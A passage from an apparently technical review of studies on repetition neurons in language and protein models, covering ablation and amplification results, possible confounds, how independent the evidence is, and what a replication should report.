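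Doubling the shared translation neurons removed about 50 loops, although they weren't chosen for their role in repetition. Doubling them may help by making good translations more probable. But in LLaMA2-7B, doubling translation neurons slightly increased the number of loops. An edit that isn't aimed at repetition can therefore change the total by dozens in one model and hardly at all in another. This is a further reason to compare the 61 loops in LLaMA2-7B with a random control.

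The labels on the two Chinese rows in the LLaMA2-13B results may be swapped. LLaMA2-7B had more loops and higher BLEU scores when it translated from English to Chinese, but the LLaMA2-13B results are listed with more loops and higher BLEU scores from Chinese to English (30.76, compared with 21.55 from English to Chinese). Swapping the labels would change the counts by a few loops but would not change the conclusion.

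Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their neuron method is "not stable" for repetition in this model. They suggest that repetition is more complicated than the errors the method can fix, or that the theory of knowledge neurons is too simple.

### Why ablation might weaken with size

Ablating the same number of neurons may have less effect in a larger model because they make up a smaller share of its neurons. Ablating 600 neurons switches off 0.2% of the neurons in Gemma-2B, but 0.1% in a model with twice as many. If this is the reason, ablating twice as many neurons in the larger model should restore the effect.

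A larger model may also have more redundant components that can keep a loop going, so that switching off one group leaves enough of the others. Ablating twice as many neurons might then still do little, and the effect would grow only once the ablation reached most of these components.

Gemma-7B's response to amplification fits redundancy better. If several groups of neurons can each sustain a loop, removing one group changes little, but strongly amplifying one may be enough to start a loop. If the neurons were too small a share of the model, amplifying them should have less effect too. However, adding 1.0 can push a neuron beyond its normal range, and most of these neurons are in Gemma-7B's last layer, where no later layer can counteract the change. The strong effect may therefore reflect the intervention more than how natural loops work.

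The neurons could also contribute just as much in the larger model but determine less often whether a loop continues. Suppose they add 1.0 to the score of the token that continues the loop in both models. If that token scores 0.8 above the next-highest token in the small model and 3.0 above it in the large one, ablation ends the loop only in the small model. Measuring these gaps on the same looping texts in both models would show whether larger models have weaker repetition neurons or just more firmly established loops.

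The window length may also affect the results. Hiraoka and Inui varied it only for Gemma-2B, and a length that works well for that model may work less well for selecting neurons in Gemma-7B.

LLaMA-3.1-8B doesn't fit a steady decline in ablation's effect as models get larger. Doan and colleagues removed up to 40% of its loops by ablating neurons in late layers, more than Hiraoka and Inui removed in any of their smaller models. The two studies also differ in model family, the depth of the ablated neurons and the sample of loops, and any of these could matter more than size.

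A clean test would compare models of several sizes from one family, all trained on the same data. Pythia would be a good choice, since Mahaut and Franzon have already measured how often its models loop at three sizes.

### The Japanese model

LLM-jp-3-1.8B is the only model in the table that the researchers chose for a language other than English. Its layer profile resembles those of the English models, and interventions on its neurons change the number of loops in the expected directions. But the side effects are very different from those in the English models, where ablation did moderate damage and amplification did severe damage. In LLM-jp-3-1.8B, ablating even a fairly small number of repetition neurons substantially raises perplexity on WikiText-2, while amplifying them leaves perplexity largely unaffected.

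Hiraoka and Inui suggest that repetition neurons may be specific to a language. On this reading, neurons that respond to repetition in Japanese have another function in English, so removing them makes the model's English text worse.

The researchers identified the neurons in LLM-jp-3-1.8B using repetitive Japanese text, but they measured how ablation affected perplexity only on English articles. If ablation raised perplexity just as much on Japanese articles, the neurons would be important to the model in general. The comparison with the other models doesn't isolate the effect of language either, because this model also differs from them in its training and number of neurons.

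The two perplexity results are also hard to combine into one account of what the neurons do in English. Ablation suggests that English depends on them heavily, and amplification suggests that it hardly responds to them. Differences in the size of the activations could produce this pattern without any role for language:

| Usual activation | Removed by setting to zero | Added by amplification | Stronger intervention |
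|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1 | Ablation |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | Amplification |

If the top neurons have large activations in the Japanese model and small ones in the English models, ablation should do more damage than amplification in the Japanese model, and the reverse should hold in the English models. Hiraoka and Inui don't report typical activations for each model, so this is only a possibility. It would also have to explain why adding 1.0 to the activations starts loops in the Japanese model. The two are compatible because one changed token can start a loop, whereas perplexity is averaged over a whole text.

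In the translation study by Wang, Li and colleagues, ablating the same five neurons in LLaMA2-7B reduced loops in German, Chinese and English output. This suggests that some repetition neurons are shared across languages. It does not show how common they are, because the researchers kept only neurons that appeared on the lists for different translation directions, a filter that would have discarded any specific to one language. In LLaMA2-13B, ablating the shared neurons worked less well than ablating those found in one direction alone.

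Researchers could test both readings in a single bilingual model. They would rank neurons separately on Japanese and English loops, then ablate the top neurons from each ranking and count loops in both languages. If the neurons are language-specific, ablating each set should mainly reduce loops in the language used to find it. Perplexity on Japanese and English articles would show whether the side effects follow the same pattern.

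### Protein models

Protein language models generate sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They can also produce repetitive output, either short patterns such as AGAGAG or long runs of one amino acid. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* compares several ways of preventing this in ProtGPT2 and ESM3. It mainly proposes a steering method called UCCS, and one of the baselines is "neuron deactivation", which switches off the units most closely related to repetition.

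Each of these units is one coordinate of the hidden state, the vector that passes from layer to layer, rather than an MLP neuron. An MLP neuron adds its output vector to many coordinates, and each coordinate sums contributions from many neurons and attention heads. Zeroing a coordinate therefore removes a small part of what many components contribute, rather than the whole contribution of one.

The study ranks units by how strongly their activation correlates with the sequence's entropy, a measure of how evenly the sequence uses the different amino acids. Repetitive sequences usually have low entropy. Because the ranking ignores the sign of the correlation, it selects both units whose activation rises with repetition and units whose activation falls. Zeroing the two kinds together could have opposite effects on repetition, which would partly cancel.

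The researchers tried switching off 8, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 units and kept the number that best balanced two scores. The diversity score combines entropy, the variety of short patterns and the absence of long runs, so a higher value means less repetition. The other score estimates how likely the protein is to fold into a stable structure. The table shows the results for ProtGPT2 when it generates proteins from scratch or from the first 10% of a natural protein. Ranges cover three protein databases.

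| Method | Diversity, from nothing | Folding, from nothing | Diversity, from a natural start | Folding, from a natural start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.728 | 0.621 | 0.836 | 0.704 |
| Correlated units off | 0.718–0.734 | 0.610–0.615 | 0.827–0.836 | 0.701–0.709 |
| Repetition penalty | 0.780 | 0.622 | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| UCCS steering | 0.824–0.845 | 0.703–0.722 | 0.877–0.890 | 0.725–0.743 |

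Switching the units off made almost no difference in ProtGPT2, even though the ranking was based on entropy, which makes up a third of the diversity score. That score changed by at most 0.010, about as much as it varied between runs of the unchanged model. Steering did reduce the repetition, as did a penalty that makes tokens less probable once the model has used them.

In ESM3, switching off the selected units moderately improved both the repetition and folding scores when the model generated proteins from scratch. When it continued natural proteins from one of the databases, repetition fell but the folding score got worse. The study calls such methods unstable.

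ESM3 also fills in many positions of a sequence at once over a series of steps, rather than generating it from left to right, so a loop has no onset in the sense that Δ requires. The protein results can't confirm or refute those for MLP neurons, because they involve different units, a different ranking and, in ESM3, a different way of generating sequences. They do show that units can correlate with repetition without giving much control over it.

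### How independent is the evidence?

The same group produced the rankings by Δ for eight of the nine text models. Hiraoka and Inui are co-authors of the paper by Doan and colleagues, which adopts their rule for loops, their 30-token windows and their score. The second paper adds models and a comparison of depths, but it can't be used to detect a fault in the shared method. If Δ picks out neurons with large activations or neurons that drift with position, it will do so in both papers.

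Wang, Li and colleagues ran the only independent test of the three. They work at different institutions from the other group and use a different ranking, task and definition of a loop. These differences make agreement between the studies more convincing, but they also make disagreement harder to interpret, because any of them could be the cause. Their results match the other group's in LLaMA2-7B, where ablation reduced loops, but not in LLaMA2-13B.

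LLaMA2-13B is the only model both groups tested, so it would be a natural choice for comparing the two rankings. Doan and colleagues plot the loops that remain after ablation in this model but don't discuss the result. Running both rankings on the same looping texts would show whether attribution selects the wrong neurons in this model or no small set of neurons has much effect.

Four of the nine models are LLaMA models and two are Gemma models, so they are not a broad sample either. None of the three studies covers models trained to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. Such models may produce different loops from those in the core studies, and a rule that counts only exact copies as repetition could miss many of them.

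The closest evidence comes from studies that used other methods. Lazaridis and colleagues edited Gemma 4 models, and Wang, Yang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise repetition. Neither study tests whether neurons with a high Δ cause loops in those models.

Mixture-of-experts models would require a change to the score itself. In these models, each MLP layer contains many separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If a neuron counts as zero whenever the router skips its expert, its mean activation is

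$$a_n = p_n \, m_n,$$

where $p_n$ is the share of tokens that reach the expert and $m_n$ is the neuron's mean activation on those tokens. The activation difference is then

$$\Delta_n = p_n^{\text{after}} m_n^{\text{after}} - p_n^{\text{before}} m_n^{\text{before}}.$$

Suppose a neuron always has an activation of 1.0 when its expert is in use. If the router sends the expert 10% of tokens before the onset and 40% afterwards, Δ is 0.3, although the neuron hasn't changed its response. The same shift in routing would also raise Δ for every other neuron in that expert. A study of these models should therefore report $p_n$ and $m_n$ separately.

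### What a replication should report

The gaps in the existing studies suggest what a new one should publish for each model:

1. The rule for loops, the decoding method and the number of distinct prompts. Repeated versions of one sentence should count as a group.
2. The layer and index of every selected neuron, with its Δ, its usual activation and its attribution score if available.
3. How many of the top neurons come back when the researchers rank them on a second sample of loops, and how many also score highly on loop-free texts with false onsets.
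4. The number of loops before and after ablation as plain counts, for every number of neurons tried. About 250 looping texts per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between reductions of 25% and 15%. With 100 texts, a difference of that size could easily go unnoticed.
5. The same counts for several random sets of neurons from the same layers, matched for the damage they do to ordinary text.
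6. The change in the probability of the next copied token on fixed looping text, which also captures contributions too small to end a loop.
7. Perplexity before and after each intervention, in every language the study covers, along with samples of the new text.
8. Which texts the researchers used to choose the settings. The final counts should come from others.

Most of these checks require little extra computation. Doan and colleagues spent 15 to 20 hours per model generating their looping texts, but each ablation setting took only about five minutes. Publishing the counts behind the existing plots would take even less computation and would show how much the effect varies across the eight models ranked by Δ.
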